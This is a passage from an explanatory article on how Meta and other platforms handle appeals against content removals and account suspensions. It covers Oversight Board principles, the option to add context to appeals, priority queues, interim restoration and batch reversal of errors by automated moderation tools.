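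In a June 2026 decision that set out its view of account appeals, the Board agreed with Meta that an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers deserved a permanent ban for posting threats to shoot a journalist. But Meta had acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Personal contacts can therefore matter as much for getting a post removed as for getting one restored.

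The Oversight Board wrote that appeals are not effective if a company puts a decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritise human review in difficult cases. It also wants companies to disclose any role automation or a government request played in a ban. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations, so Meta doesn't have to respond to each one.

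### Quicker and broader remedies

Between August and November 2023, on the Board's advice, Meta began letting Facebook and Instagram users add context to their appeals, which gives reviewers new information. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of the users added context. Meta has since extended the option to all its content rules, but there is no published figure on whether adding context makes an appeal more likely to succeed.

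Reading that much context takes a lot of labour. At one minute each, 7 million appeals under a single policy would occupy about 700 full-time reviewers for the month. Language models could do this work quickly, and unlike a simple classifier, they can take a written explanation into account. But the explanation is useless if software relies only on an earlier score, as it did in the Al-Shifa appeal.

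In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram don't "appear to allow users to provide explanations or supporting evidence", The Capitol Forum reported. This seems to conflict with the Board's account. One possible explanation is that users mostly choose from a list of labels, such as satire or awareness-raising, and can't attach evidence that the label is true.

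Priority queues would let reviewers take urgent appeals first. If a post's remaining audience halves every six hours, a post removed an hour ago can still reach 89% of its audience, while one removed a day ago can reach only 6%. A reviewer who takes appeals in order of arrival will start with the older post while the newer one loses its audience. Taking the newest first would preserve more of the audience, but during a long surge some people would never get an answer. A platform could reserve some reviewers for urgent appeals and let each user mark only one appeal a month as urgent to prevent overuse. No platform appears to have published a trial of this.

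Meta's Trusted Partner programme formalises the kind of personal contact that helped the clinic. Civil society organisations in the programme can report mistakes to Meta and explain the local context. SMEX, a member, told the Oversight Board that Meta had left a number of its requests unanswered in 2025 and that some accounts remained suspended indefinitely. It also said Meta had repeatedly suspended activists and women who reported on violence against minorities in Syria. SMEX is campaigning for better treatment, and it did not say how many requests went unanswered or how long replies typically took. Even a responsive channel would mainly help people who know about organisations like SMEX.

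A platform could also restore a post while it considers the appeal. Based on Instagram's EU figures for spam, this would have temporarily restored about 3.5 posts that Meta still judged to be spam for every one that it accepted as legitimate. That would be tolerable if most reviews took an hour, but spammers would learn to appeal everything. If they had appealed all 6.8 million removals, the ratio would have been more than 100 to one. Restoring only one post at a time, and only for accounts with a long and varied history, would remove most of the incentive, though it would exclude newcomers. Like review before action, this remedy suits suspected spam better than the most harmful content.

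**Batch reversal** would help people who never appeal. Suppose a filter wrongly removes comments by 10,000 people who each posted the same two-word slogan, and 4% of them appeal, the same rate as for Instagram's spam removals. If the platform decides each appeal correctly but separately, it will restore 400 comments and leave 9,600 offline. If it notices after the first 20 successful appeals that they all concern the same slogan, it can restore all 10,000 comments and cancel any strikes.

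Meta already has part of this system. It monitors how many appeals succeed against each automated tool, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. They might check whether a rate limit is stopping bots, have people label a sample of a classifier's recent decisions, or re-examine an entry in a matching bank. But Meta does not say how quickly this happens, or whether it then restores everything the faulty tool removed. The process was once so slow that the Colombian cartoon stayed in the bank despite more than 200 successful appeals.

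Only successful appeals should trigger batch reversal, since an organised group could flood the platform with unsuccessful ones. Batch reversal is safest for exact copies of an image. The same words can be a chant in one comment and a threat in another, so a reviewer would need to check a sample of identical comments before restoring them all. For suspensions, the batch could be every account that one rule suspended within the same few hours. If Meta found that a rate limit had wrongly suspended a national protest coalition at 1:30 p.m., it could immediately check whether the same limit had also suspended the local groups.
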